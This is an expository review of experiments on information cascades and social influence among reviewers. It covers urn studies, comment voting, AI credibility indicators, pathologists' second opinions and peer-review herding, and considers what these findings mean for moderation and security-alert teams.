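With only six people, a cascade has little time to collapse. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with sequences of 20 and 40 people, in which cascades formed, broke and formed again. The classical model predicts that every cascade will last to the end of its sequence. According to a 2004 draft of the paper, this happened in only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 people and 8 of the 116 sequences of 40. A typical sequence contained at least three cascades.

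Goeree and colleagues found that 84% of participants who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it. Anderson and Holt's participants broke cascades more than 25% of the time when their own ball contradicted the cascade, and less than 5% of the time when it agreed. A lone dissent is therefore good evidence that the dissenter drew a contradicting ball, and later participants can use that information.

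How long a cascade lasted depended heavily on the quality of the private evidence:

| Chance that a draw points to the right urn | Sequences with an unbroken cascade |
|---|---|
| 56% | 5 of 172 (3%) |
| 67% | 20 of 150 (13%) |
| 75% | 28 of 30 (93%) |

The last row comes from a single extra session of 20-person sequences, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because people break cascades when doing so costs them little. Suppose two people have guessed A and the third draws a ball that points to B. If draws are right 56% of the time, A is only 1.25 times as likely as B. With $1 for a correct guess and 10 cents for a wrong one, guessing B instead of A costs her an average of 10 cents. If draws are right 75% of the time, A is three times as likely as B, and guessing B would cost her an average of 45 cents.

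By this logic, cascades among skilled reviewers would be harder to break than those among poor ones. They would also be wrong less often. In the classical model, about 39% of cascades settle on the wrong answer if private judgments are right 56% of the time, and 10% do if those judgments are right 75% of the time.

When cascades broke, groups tended to move towards the truth, though slowly. After a correct cascade broke, the next one was wrong in less than 6% of cases. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct in about 21% of cases, and in the rest the group went back to the same wrong urn. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but are less likely to make mistakes that would lose them more. Every decision then carries a little information, so an endless sequence would eventually reach the right answer. They also found that participants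 gave their own draws more weight than this model implies, which made the group learn slightly faster.

A single post or alert rarely gets enough reviews for any of this to help. A record of similar cases might include enough, since a team can close hundreds of alerts of one type in a month. But the correction depends on later reviewers seeing the occasional dissent, and a note such as "colleagues upheld the last nine flags" leaves out an override made just before those nine.

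### Better individual answers, worse majorities

Urn experiments give people evidence in an artificial form. Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, instead asked questions that people had to think about. The questions included which of two shapes was larger, which of two paintings was by Van Gogh, and whether the French Revolution began in 1776 or 1789. Some participants answered in sequence and could see how many earlier participants had chosen each of the two answers, while others answered without that information.

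On the 25 laboratory questions that most people answered correctly on their own, seeing the count made individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate. Across eight sessions, the majority was wrong in 21 of 200 cases when people answered independently and in 40 of 200 when they saw the count, according to totals added up from Frey and van de Rijt's figures. Independent answers produced more correct majorities in seven sessions, and the eighth was a tie.

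Seeing each other's answers can make individuals more accurate and their majority less accurate. Suppose the earlier group of 11, who were each right 70% of the time on their own, can now see each other's answers. On eight questions out of ten, the group moves towards the right answer and 90% of people choose it. On the other two, it moves towards the wrong answer and only 10% choose the right one. The average person's accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, but the majority's falls from about 92% to 80%.

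When a moderation team decides posts by majority, letting moderators see how colleagues voted on the same post may raise each moderator's accuracy score but make the team's decisions worse. A manager who sees the scores rise could easily conclude that the change worked.

A second experiment, run online, included groups of 100. On easy questions, the groups eventually recovered from early mistakes. On difficult questions, if the first few people answered wrong, the majority was still wrong after 100 answers, according to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*. This conflicts only partly with the self-correcting cascades, because in Goeree and colleagues' 40-person sequences with the weakest draws, 89% of the wrong cascades that broke and re-formed did so on the same wrong urn.

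When most people get a question wrong on their own, a majority of independent answers is usually wrong too, and the larger the group, the more likely this is. On such questions, letting people see the count raised the share of correct majorities in the 100-person groups from 9% to 30%, but made no clear difference in groups of 15. The evidence is thin because participants answered few questions of this kind, but it is consistent with the arithmetic of majority voting. If a new type of scam fools most analysts, it will usually fool most of a group of ten working separately, and seeing a few dissents might help those who would otherwise be fooled.

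### Counting the same evidence more than once

People can also go wrong when they combine what others tell them. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate an unknown number from reports that partly repeated each other. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. Participants saw the first estimate directly, and three intermediaries each gave them the average of the first estimate and a different one of the other three. Participants knew how the intermediaries worked.

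Suppose the first computer's estimate is 200 and the other three are all 100. The best guess is the average of the four, 125. The participant sees 200, 150, 150 and 150. She can recover the original estimates, because each 150 is the average of 200 and that computer's own estimate, which must be 100. If she averages the four reports, she gets 162.5. The first computer's estimate then has a weight of five eighths instead of one quarter.

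Many participants did roughly this, while others worked out the correct answer. Most could do the arithmetic, but many didn't think to look for the overlap. When Enke and Zimmermann drew their attention to the independent estimates behind the reports, their answers improved substantially.

An AI risk score can have the same role as the first computer in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment. If three analysts each set their score halfway between the AI's and the one they would have given alone, a manager who averages all four scores gives the AI's five eighths of the weight. Unlike Enke and Zimmermann's participants, the manager can't correct for this, because she doesn't know how far each analyst moved towards the AI's score. She would avoid the problem if the analysts recorded their scores before seeing the AI's.

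### A random first vote

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether later people agree with an early opinion because it influenced them or because it was right. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, solved this by assigning the early opinion at random, so that it did not depend on the quality of what was being judged. They worked with a social news website where users vote comments up or down and see the running score. Users posted 101,281 comments over five months, and the researchers gave some comments a single up-vote, gave others a single down-vote and left the rest alone.

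The first person to see a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see an untouched comment. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. An artificial down-vote made further down-votes more likely, but it also prompted other users to correct the score with up-votes, which cancelled the effect.

Muchnik and colleagues attribute the effects to changed opinions, changes in who voted and a general habit of voting comments up. The habit probably matters most for reviewers, because it suggests that an early error persists when it agrees with what people tend to do anyway. In a security queue where analysts close nine alerts out of ten, such an error would be a wrong closure. Nobody has shown that analysts behave this way, but they have another reason to correct wrong escalations more often than wrong closures,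 because someone investigates escalated alerts.

Conlon, Healy and Yoon (2016), in *Information Cascades with Informative Ratings*, found a similar lean towards one answer in an urn experiment. They described the choice as a purchase, in which participants could take a gamble that paid off if the urn was the good one, or pass and get nothing. In theory, cascades of buying and of passing should have been about equally common, but buying cascades were nearly four times as common. Once they accounted for this preference for buying, participants seemed to overweight their own draws much less. Some apparent confidence in one's own evidence may therefore be a preference for one of the options.

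In another version of the experiment, every buyer left an honest but unreliable rating, which broke some cascades. People who declined to buy left no rating, so a group that wrongly declined got no new information from outside. Analysts who close security alerts have the same problem. The author of a wrongly removed post may appeal, but an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may hear nothing until the attacker does some damage.

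### Too little following and too much counting

These findings seem to conflict. In urn experiments, people give others' decisions too little weight, while Enke and Zimmermann's participants counted repeated opinions as if they were new. This is partly because the two groups had different tasks. An urn participant compares other people's guesses with a ball she drew herself, whereas Enke and Zimmermann's participants had no evidence of their own and only had to combine reports. A reviewer with a case in front of her is more like the urn participant, so she may well discount her colleagues' decisions too heavily. Her manager, reading a tally of those decisions, is more like Enke and Zimmermann's participants and may well count every decision in full.

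One person can also make both mistakes. If reviewers are right 70% of the time on their own, an independent verdict from a colleague should add 0.85 to the log-odds. Suppose every reviewer instead adds only 0.3 for each verdict she sees. The first three reviewers follow their own judgment, because two earlier verdicts add up to at most 0.6. If those three agree, their verdicts add up to 0.9, which outweighs the 0.85 from the fourth reviewer's own judgment. She therefore goes along with them whatever she thinks, and so does everyone after her.

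The record then contains only three independent judgments, however long it gets, and they give odds of almost 13 to 1 that the shared verdict is right. After three verdicts, the next reviewer believes the odds are only about 2.5 to 1, so she trusts the record too little. After 20 verdicts, she believes they are about 400 to 1, when they are still almost 13 to 1. The two mistakes cancel out at eight or nine verdicts.

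If reviewers do think like this, they need opposite advice depending on how many earlier verdicts they see. A reviewer who sees one or two may need a reminder that her colleagues probably had good reasons, while one who sees a tally of 40 needs to know how many of those people formed their own view. None of the experiments above tested this combination directly, and the weight of 0.3 is only an example.

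### What urns and votes leave out

An ambiguous post can look worse to a moderator who knows that colleagues removed it. Urn experiments exclude this kind of anchoring by design, because a participant who draws a light ball can see that it is light, however many people have guessed the dark urn. The experiments may therefore understate how much a record of peers' decisions affects people who have to interpret what they see.

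Participants in urn experiments are also given their evidence, whereas reviewers have to work for theirs. The finding that people favour their own evidence is therefore weak grounds for predicting whether they will make the effort to collect it.

In Goeree and colleagues' experiment, participants learned the right answer at the end of each round, and their pay depended only on accuracy. Reviewers often never find out whether they were right, and their employer may score them on agreement with a second reviewer. Accountability could reduce copying or increase it. A radiologist who might have to defend her reading in court has a reason to look more carefully, but also a reason to stay close to her colleagues' readings.

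Many of the participants were students, although other researchers have run urn tasks with finance professionals. Training should improve a reviewer's private judgments, but she may not rely on them more, since cascades lasted longest in the session with the best private evidence. Nobody in these experiments saw an AI prediction, so the results don't show how people treat the judgments of colleagues who may all have relied on the same prediction.

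The voting experiment involved real users and real content, but a vote on a comment is partly a matter of taste, and users could choose which comments to vote on. A reviewer has to decide every case she opens, so any part of the 25% rise that came from changes in who chose to vote wouldn't apply to her work.

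## Experiments that show people both an AI prediction and their peers' answers

Participants in the urn and voting experiments had no AI to consult. The closest laboratory match to a team whose members all see the same AI flag is the experiment in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022). People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged whether news stories about COVID-19 were real or fake.

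### Eleven people and one news story

Eleven people judged each story in turn. Each participant read the story and gave a first verdict. She then saw the actual final verdicts of everyone before her, in order, and gave her own, which the next person also saw.

The researchers ran 480 of these sequences with 40 stories, half of them fake. In a third of the sequences, nobody saw an AI prediction. In another third, everyone saw the prediction before giving a first verdict. In the rest, everyone saw it after their first verdict, alongside the list of verdicts. In the sequences with a prediction, the participant's peers had seen it too, so the peers' verdicts weren't independent of it.

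People moved towards the AI's prediction whether it was right or wrong. Individuals and groups therefore judged stories more accurately when the AI was right and less accurately when it was wrong. The prediction made little difference to whether people said they would share a story. In a second experiment, only some participants saw their peers' verdicts. A prediction shown before people formed their own view affected these participants more than the others, as one would expect if peers pass on the AI's influence.

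In 2026, Lu and colleagues used the 480 sequences to test their model, in which everyone follows a flag that is more accurate than they are. The AI was right about 30 of the 40 stories (75%), while people judging without help in a pilot study were right 51.5% of the time. If the model held exactly, all 11 people in each sequence would have copied the AI. All 11 did so in only 7 of the 160 sequences where the prediction came first and 19 of the 160 where it came later. The first person in line, who had no peers to follow, agreed with the AI about 65% of the time, and agreement didn't rise steadily further down the line.

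When the AI was right, the majority of the 11 was right in 71% of sequences. When the AI was wrong, the majority was right in only 33% of sequences if the prediction came first and 38% if it came later. Overall, groups with the AI were right about 62% of the time, compared with about 54% for groups without one, but they did worse than the AI alone.

### What one AI prediction was worth

Lu and colleagues estimated the weight of three influences on each final verdict: the person's first verdict, the AI's prediction, and the margin by which earlier verdicts favoured one answer. Only the ratios between these weights are meaningful. To compare the AI with people's own impressions, the researchers used only the group that saw the prediction later, because the AI hadn't influenced that group's first verdicts. In that group, one AI prediction had about half the weight of a person's own impression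 (0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67) and about as much weight as 3.5 peers.

If a person's own impression has a weight of 1, the AI's prediction has a weight of 0.49 and each peer's verdict about 0.15. Suppose a participant thinks a story is real, but the AI predicts that it is fake. If her peers are evenly split, she will usually keep her verdict. If four more of them chose "fake" than "real", the weight against her is 0.49 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.09, and she will usually switch. Without the AI, she would usually need a margin of seven peers to switch. But her peers had also seen the AI's prediction, so it influences her both directly and through their verdicts.

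These are only tendencies. Some people keep their verdict even when the weight against them is above 1, so the record can keep gaining a little information.

When people saw the prediction before judging the story, it had as much weight as 6.1 peers, compared with 3.5 when they saw it later. Lu and colleagues conclude that an early prediction anchors people more strongly. But the ratio may be higher mainly because people who saw the prediction first paid less attention to their peers. In the more detailed estimates, the AI's weight was almost the same whether the prediction came first (0.47) or later (0.42), while the weight of peers was about a third lower when the prediction came first. The first person in line also agreed with the AI equally often in both groups. However, weights from different groups are hard to compare, because a group that answers less consistently will seem to give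 everything less weight.

People varied widely around these averages. Among those who saw the prediction later, about 20% gave it roughly 1.8 times the weight of their own impression. These people tended to adopt the AI's verdict even when they were first in line, so their verdicts gave the next person little new evidence. Another 46% gave the AI only about 0.3 times the weight of their own impression, and the remaining 34% did not clearly fit either type.

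A sequence of 11 people would include about two who follow the AI immediately. If those two come first, they together add 0.30 to the AI's weight of 0.49, and a third person who disagrees faces a combined weight of 0.79. In the sequences without an AI, Lu and colleagues found no comparable group that gave a single peer's verdict as much weight as their own impression.

These weights come from people who knew little about the subject. Their unaided accuracy was near chance, so they should have given the AI about 18 times the weight of their own impression, but on average they gave it half. They would have been more accurate if they had copied it. A moderator who is right 70% of the time on her own should give the same AI only 1.3 times the weight of her impression. The participants had few good private judgments, so the experiment can't show whether a peer record and an AI flag lead people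 to disregard such judgments.

People also tended to form similar impressions of a story. The share of groups that agreed with the AI ranged from 12% on one story to 100% on another, and about a third of groups disagreed with the AI whether it was right or wrong. A run of matching verdicts could therefore mean that the story looked false to nearly everyone, with little imitation.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, ran three similar experiments with health headlines. Participants saw the verdicts of real earlier participants, plus one that the researchers had inserted and attributed to an expert. The AI influenced people partly through their peers' verdicts. People also gave those verdicts slightly less weight when most of them agreed with the AI. This resembles the "echo-discount" in Wang's model, but wrong AI predictions still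 misled people.

### A second opinion beside the AI's

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, used peers who had never seen the AI's prediction. Participants from Mechanical Turk decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with the help of an AI that classified 15 of them correctly. The researchers had first asked 34 other workers to judge the same reviews without the AI. From those workers they chose three who often agreed with the AI (77% of the time), three who agreed half the time and three who rarely agreed (30%).

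The first experiment had 428 participants. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw one peer's verdict on every review. Those who saw a peer's verdict followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. When the peers usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Accuracy didn't change significantly.

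For an AI that is right with probability *a*, those reactions improve accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × 12 > *a* × 6

This is true only if the AI is right less than about two thirds of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same reactions would lower accuracy by about four percentage points.

The second experiment had 516 participants. The researchers told some of them that the second opinion came from another worker and others that it came from a second AI, but the opinions came from the same workers in both cases. The label made no clear difference, which suggests that people were responding to the opinion itself rather than to social pressure. Participants again relied less on the AI, and two of the four groups with a second opinion were significantly less accurate than the group without one.

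In the third experiment, with 336 participants, people saw a peer's verdict only if they clicked a button. Nearly two thirds of those who had the button never used it. As a whole, the groups with the button rejected more correct predictions than the group without it, and their over-reliance didn't fall significantly.

Lu and colleagues found a promising result among 31 people who asked for their peers' opinions at least once and whose peers usually agreed with the AI. Each was matched with a similar person who couldn't ask for opinions. The 31 accepted 47% of wrong predictions, compared with 61% in the matched group, and didn't reject significantly more correct ones. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 44 people asked for opinions from peers who seldom agreed with the AI. They also accepted fewer wrong predictions, but they rejected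 more correct ones.

Participants who used the button asked for help only slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. They may also have been more careful to begin with, and matching on traits such as age and education can't fully correct for that. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that offering second opinions on request works as a remedy.

### Why disagreement and agreement differ

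Lu and colleagues also estimated how a peer's verdict on one review changed a participant's answer on that review. For peers who usually agreed with the AI, their estimates imply these figures for a typical participant and review:

| Peer's verdict | Chance of following a right prediction | Chance of following a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None shown | 87% | 79% |
| Agrees with the AI | 83% | 71% |
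| Disagrees with the AI | 67% | 55% |

A peer's disagreement can strengthen oversight by giving the reviewer a reason to look at the case again. Participants spent longer on each review when their peers often disagreed with the AI. But they became almost as sceptical of correct predictions as of wrong ones, so they don't seem to have used the extra time to work out who was right.

Disagreement is useful only if it is more common when the AI is wrong. The peers who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with 40% of its wrong predictions and 18% of its right ones, so their disagreement multiplied the odds of an error by about 2.3. The peers who seldom agreed with the AI disagreed with 73% of its wrong predictions and 69% of its right ones, which made their disagreement almost worthless as evidence. Participants reacted about as strongly to both. (These percentages come from only three peers in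 each group, and the AI was wrong about only five of the 20 film reviews.)

In this experiment, people didn't follow the AI more when a peer agreed with it, although in theory such agreement weakens oversight by making another check less valuable. When the AI was wrong, people whose peer agreed with it followed it somewhat less than people who saw no peer. They may have trusted the AI less in general because they had seen peers contradict it on other reviews. They also had little room to rely on it more, since people followed most predictions anyway.

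People may find advice more persuasive when several advisers agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time. High agreement among the AIs led people to rely on them too much, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Because the advisers were all AIs, this is only indirect evidence about how people respond to colleagues.

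Unlike the peers in the film experiments, colleagues at work have usually seen the AI flag, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the flag is correct. Suppose a colleague is right 70% of the time when she judges for herself, but half the time she adopts the flag instead. She then agrees with 85% of correct flags and 65% of wrong ones, so her agreement raises the odds that a flag is correct by a factor of only 1.3. If she always judged for herself, the factor would be 2.3.

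Her disagreement, unlike her agreement, is as informative as if she always judged for herself, because she can disagree only when she has considered the case. She disagrees with 15% of right flags and 35% of wrong ones, so her disagreement multiplies the odds of an error by 2.3. A reviewer who gives her agreement and disagreement equal weight will therefore be too confident in a flag when she agrees with it.

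### Harder tasks

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) compared advice attributed to an algorithm with advice attributed to other people in three online experiments with about 1,500 participants. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw a suggested number and could then revise their estimate. A label described the suggestion as either the estimate of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. The researchers supplied the same number under both labels, so the experiments had no real peers and measured only how people react to the label.

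Bogert and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first answer towards the suggestion. Someone who guesses 100, sees 200 and changes her answer to 150 has moved 50% of the way. In the first experiment, where the suggestion was always correct, people moved 11 percentage points further towards the algorithm's number than towards the crowd's on easy photographs. They relied more on both sources when the photographs were hard, moving about 13 points further towards the crowd's number and about 17 points further towards the algorithm's than they did on easy ones. The gap between the two sources therefore widened only slightly.

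In the second experiment, each person received both kinds of advice, but on different photographs. They clearly preferred the algorithm only on the hard ones. In the third, some suggestions were double the true number. People gave these less weight, and the reduction was slightly larger for the algorithm (14 points against 11). A number that is double the true one can look wrong at a glance, but a "malicious" verdict on an alert may give an analyst no such clue.

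These results seem to conflict with the weights from the news experiment, where a margin of four peers outweighed the AI. Here, a supposed crowd of 5,000 had less influence than one algorithm, perhaps because counting heads in a photograph seems like a job for a machine. No participant saw the algorithm and the crowd give different numbers for the same photograph, so the experiments don't show which one people would follow when the two differ.

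### What colleagues usually do

Colleagues can also influence a reviewer through their habits, even if she never sees their verdicts. In *Would I regret being different?*, 245 people imagined that they had just joined a consulting firm. They read that either their colleagues or their superior usually asked for advice from either an AI tool or a senior analyst. In the story, the new employee then chose the AI tool or the analyst, and a client complained about the resulting report. Participants rated how much they regretted the choice from 1 to 5. They did not make the choice themselves or see any AI output.

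Participants regretted using the AI more than asking the analyst, by about 1.1 points when asking the analyst was the norm and about 0.6 points when using the AI was the norm. Those who had asked the analyst felt about the same regret under either norm. Whether the norm came from colleagues or from a superior made no significant difference.

When using AI was the norm, people therefore regretted a failure with the AI less, but the norm didn't make them regret turning to a human instead. If the same is true of reviewers, an analyst whose team usually trusts the AI's flags will feel less regret about accepting a wrong one, because her colleagues would have accepted it too. That could make her less careful. But the experiment measured regret after a bad outcome, so it gives no direct evidence about how often people accept AI output or whether they are right to.

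### From crowd workers to professional reviewers

In the experiments with film reviews, participants earned $1.20 plus a bonus of up to $1. They spent an average of five to eight seconds on each review, although every review had at least 280 words. Nobody can read that much in eight seconds, so many participants can't have formed a proper private judgment. Moderators who have 15 to 20 seconds per item work under similar pressure, but radiologists have specialist training and much more at stake.

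The AIs were also weak by current standards. Lu and colleagues chose a model that was right only about three quarters of the time to see how people reacted to its mistakes. Their participants saw only the AI's verdict, without an explanation, as did those in the original news experiment. Reviewers now often work with more accurate systems, some of which explain their verdicts. A reviewer who has seen a system get hundreds of cases right may give its next flag far more than half the weight she gives her own impression.

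The peers in the news and film experiments had judged the same case as the participant, but many peer records at work describe cases that are only similar. The weight of 0.15 per peer may therefore not hold for a note that colleagues upheld the last nine flags. Reviewers might give each decision less weight because it concerns a different case, or more weight because nine in a row impresses them more than a mixed list of verdicts.

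## Randomised experiments in which experts see other experts' verdicts

Most participants in the experiments so far knew little about what they were judging, so they had little expertise to set aside when they followed someone else. Experts are harder to study because their time is expensive and they usually deliberate in private. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) describes causal research as limited even in scientific peer review, which researchers take part in themselves. Four experiments have nevertheless randomly varied what experts saw of each other's opinions, or the conditions in which they saw them. The experts were pathologists, medical faculty, machine learning researchers and financial traders, and none of the experiments involved AI.

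### The same slides a year later

In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022), 149 dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples, each read one of five sets of 18 biopsies. They put every biopsy in one of five classes, from benign to invasive melanoma. At least a year later, they read the same set again. The researchers didn't tell them they had seen the slides before, according to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*.

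In the second round, participants saw another dermatopathologist's diagnosis for a random selection of the slides. The diagnosis was real, but the researchers always chose one more or less severe than the participant's own first reading. For the other slides, participants read that no earlier diagnosis was available.

After such a long gap, few participants would remember how they had classified a particular slide, so they were unlikely to be defending their first answer.

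When participants saw another diagnosis that was more severe than their own first reading, they were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe diagnosis as when they saw none (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). When the other diagnosis was less severe, they were 1.38 times as likely to move to a less severe one (1.19 to 1.59).

These ratios account for the fact that pathologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings. If, for example, 20% of readings would have become more severe anyway, a relative risk of 1.52 means that about 30% did so after a colleague's more severe diagnosis, so the colleague's opinion changed about 10 readings in 100. A relative risk of 1.52 can therefore describe a strong influence that still falls far short of a cascade.

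### Were the pathologists wrong to listen?

The Hospitalist (2022) reports that participants moved towards a colleague's diagnosis even when their own first reading had been correct. Those who had been right were 1.96 times as likely to move to a more severe diagnosis after seeing one from a colleague (1.31 to 2.93), and those who had been wrong were 1.46 times as likely (1.27 to 1.68). For less severe diagnoses, the two ratios were almost the same, at 1.37 and 1.32.

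Elmore called the loss of correct diagnoses the most alarming part of the data, but the design made some loss almost inevitable. Participants always saw a colleague's diagnosis that differed from their own first one, so whenever they had been right, the colleague was wrong, and anyone who listened at all would lose some correct answers. When they had been wrong, the colleague might have been right, and listening could help. The trial therefore shows that experts will give up correct diagnoses, but not that seeing a colleague's opinion makes them less accurate overall.

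*Histopathological Diagnosis of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022), a companion study by some of the same researchers, did measure overall accuracy. It compared panels of three readers on 100 biopsies. In the blinded panels, all three worked independently. In the others, the second reader saw the first diagnosis and the third saw both earlier ones. A panel's combined diagnosis was the majority's, or the middle one if all three differed. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if it was in the same class as the one three leading specialists had agreed on.

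| | Blinded panels | Panels that saw earlier diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Combined diagnosis correct | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three readers agreed | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agreed, when the combined diagnosis was wrong | 19.0% | 29.9% |

A single reader was right 65.3% of the time, and both kinds of panel improved on that by about the same amount. Seeing earlier diagnoses made agreement more common but not more accurate. The figures imply that about 6 in 100 blinded panels were unanimous and wrong, compared with about 9 in 100 panels whose readers saw earlier diagnoses. A doctor who treats three matching diagnoses as near-certain would therefore make about 50% more mistakes with the unblinded panels.

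One of the biopsies came from an invasive melanoma in the most serious class. Of the sixteen panels that read it with earlier diagnoses visible, seven placed it at least two classes too low, two of them unanimously.

Third readers also rated their confidence 0.56 points higher when they agreed with both predecessors, on a six-point scale of which they mostly used the top three points. Some of that difference is expected, because readers tend to agree on easy slides and feel sure about them. The comparison between panels also wasn't fully randomised. Kerr and colleagues assembled the blinded panels from the readings of 74 pathologists in an earlier study, while a later group of 151 gave the second and third opinions in the other panels. The two groups had similar backgrounds.

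### Felt and measured influence

Before the trial, Elmore and colleagues asked participants how earlier diagnoses affected them in their own practice. About 69% said they were "somewhat influenced" and 31% said they were "not at all influenced". None reported being greatly influenced, although 85% preferred to see the earlier diagnosis before giving a second opinion, according to Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022).

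The 31% who denied any influence also moved towards colleagues' diagnoses. After seeing a more severe diagnosis, they were 1.29 times as likely to move to a more severe one, compared with 1.64 times for those who admitted some influence. This difference could be due to chance. For less severe diagnoses, the two groups' figures were nearly identical.

The participants' denials may have been more accurate about their ordinary work than about the trial. Most pathologists in the companion study said that, as consultants, they look at the slides first and then read the earlier opinion before settling on a diagnosis. That order might reduce the earlier opinion's influence somewhat. But a manager would learn little by asking analysts whether they follow each other's dispositions, because in this trial people's answers hardly predicted what they did.

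Other features of the trial could bias the measured influence in either direction. Participants were all experienced, and knowing they were in a study may have made them more careful. Some may also have kept notes from the first round, which AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) mentions as a reason the trial could understate the effect. But the slides were harder than those in ordinary practice, which leaves more room for a colleague's opinion to influence the reader. The researchers also chose only colleagues who disagreed, so the trial doesn't measure how agreement affects a reader's care or confidence.

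Elmore recommends that doctors give second opinions without seeing the first, at least initially. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic who wasn't involved in the trial, told The Hospitalist that this has risks, because the first report sometimes contains critical information. His objection applies to reports that describe findings, whereas the trial measured the effect of seeing a diagnosis.

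### Invented scores for real grant proposals

The pathologists saw a real colleague's diagnosis, which could have been right. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues instead showed reviewers scores that carried no information. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 short proposals in a real competition for computational approaches to health problems. Reviewers gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 8.

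The next screen showed the reviewer her score beside a range, such as "2–5", which the researchers had invented but attributed to other reviewers. The whole range was randomly set above or below her score, except that very high scores were always shown with a lower range and very low scores with a higher one. She could then revise her score. To protect the applicants, the organisers used only the first scores to award the prizes.

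Reviewers changed their score in 47.1% of the 393 reviews in which they saw invented scores. In 30 control reviews, they saw only their own scores again and changed none of them. A second look can therefore explain little of the change, although with just 30 control reviews, the true rate of change among reviewers who see only their own scores could be as high as about 10%.

An earlier draft, *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, gives the sample as 277 reviewers, while the abstract of the later version gives 247 as the number who saw other reviewers' scores. The 277 probably include the 30 people in the control group, who saw none.

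All but one of the changes were towards the invented scores, and most were by one point. The middle of the invented range was on average 2.75 points from the reviewer's own score, and reviewers moved about a fifth of that distance on average, counting those who didn't move. A reviewer who thinks several others are as good as she is should move at least halfway, so by that standard these experts gave others' opinions too little weight, as participants in urn experiments did.

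Small changes in scores can still decide a competition, because one lowered score may rule out a proposal when few can win. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues, only two of six winners would still have won under the revised scores. This turnover was noise, because the invented scores had nothing to do with the proposals.

### Who changed their scores

Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, after the researchers allowed for seniority, citations, confidence and other factors. The gap was widest in subfields with few women and disappeared where about 60% of reviewers were women. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores about 25 percentage points less often than the less-cited half.

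These differences don't seem to reflect the quality of the reviews. Men and women were about equally confident, and their first scores were about as close to those of other real reviewers. A team that settles disagreements by letting people revise may therefore give extra weight to members who rarely revise, whether or not they are more accurate. In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, Teplitskiy said that it is generally good to consider other experts' opinions, and that the concern was the unequal rates of revision.

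Reviewers who had given a very high score lowered it 64% of the time, but those who had given a very low score raised it only 24% of the time. For scores in the middle, the invented range was randomly set above or below the reviewer's own score, and the direction made little difference. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that reviewers find it worse to have overlooked a serious flaw than to have been too strict. Reviewers who gave very low scores may also have had a specific objection, which a range of numbers gave them no reason to drop.

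In the biopsy trial, the shift towards severe diagnoses was larger than the shift towards milder ones, although the confidence intervals overlap. Elmore gave a similar reason for this difference, a fear of missing something. In the voting experiment, users of the social news site instead corrected unfair down-votes and added to unearned up-votes. Which errors spread most easily probably depends on which mistake people most want to avoid. If so, a moderator who is afraid of leaving abuse online would follow colleagues' decisions to remove a post more readily than their decisions to leave it up.

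The description of the other reviewers made no difference. Faculty changed 46.5% of their scores when the range supposedly came from life scientists in their own area and 47.2% when it supposedly came from data scientists. They may have thought both groups equally useful or not noticed the label.

Everyone was anonymous, so reviewers had no colleagues to please and probably changed their scores because they thought the others might know something. A real team would add social pressure. But the invented reviewers all disagreed with the participant in the same direction, which is more persuasive than the mixed opinions real colleagues usually have. The study also had no independent measure of the proposals' quality.

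### Whether the first speaker decides the outcome

In a group discussion, reviewers hear each other's arguments as well as their verdicts. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the final decision follows the opinion of the reviewer who speaks first. They ran the trial at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference, on 1,544 submissions whose reviewers disagreed.

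Three or four reviewers had already independently reviewed each paper and scored it from 1 to 6. They then discussed it online, where they could read each other's reviews and the authors' reply. For 755 papers, the researchers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. The most positive and most negative reviewers therefore tended to take part in both groups, and the groups differed mainly in the order. The researchers didn't tell the reviewers or the area chairs about the trial. The area chairs managed the discussions and helped make the final decisions. Three of the researchers also took part in the conference's decisions, but they didn't know which papers were in the trial.

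Many reviewers ignored the request, but enough complied to change who spoke first. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. Reviewers who spoke first had given the paper an average of 4.03 points in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

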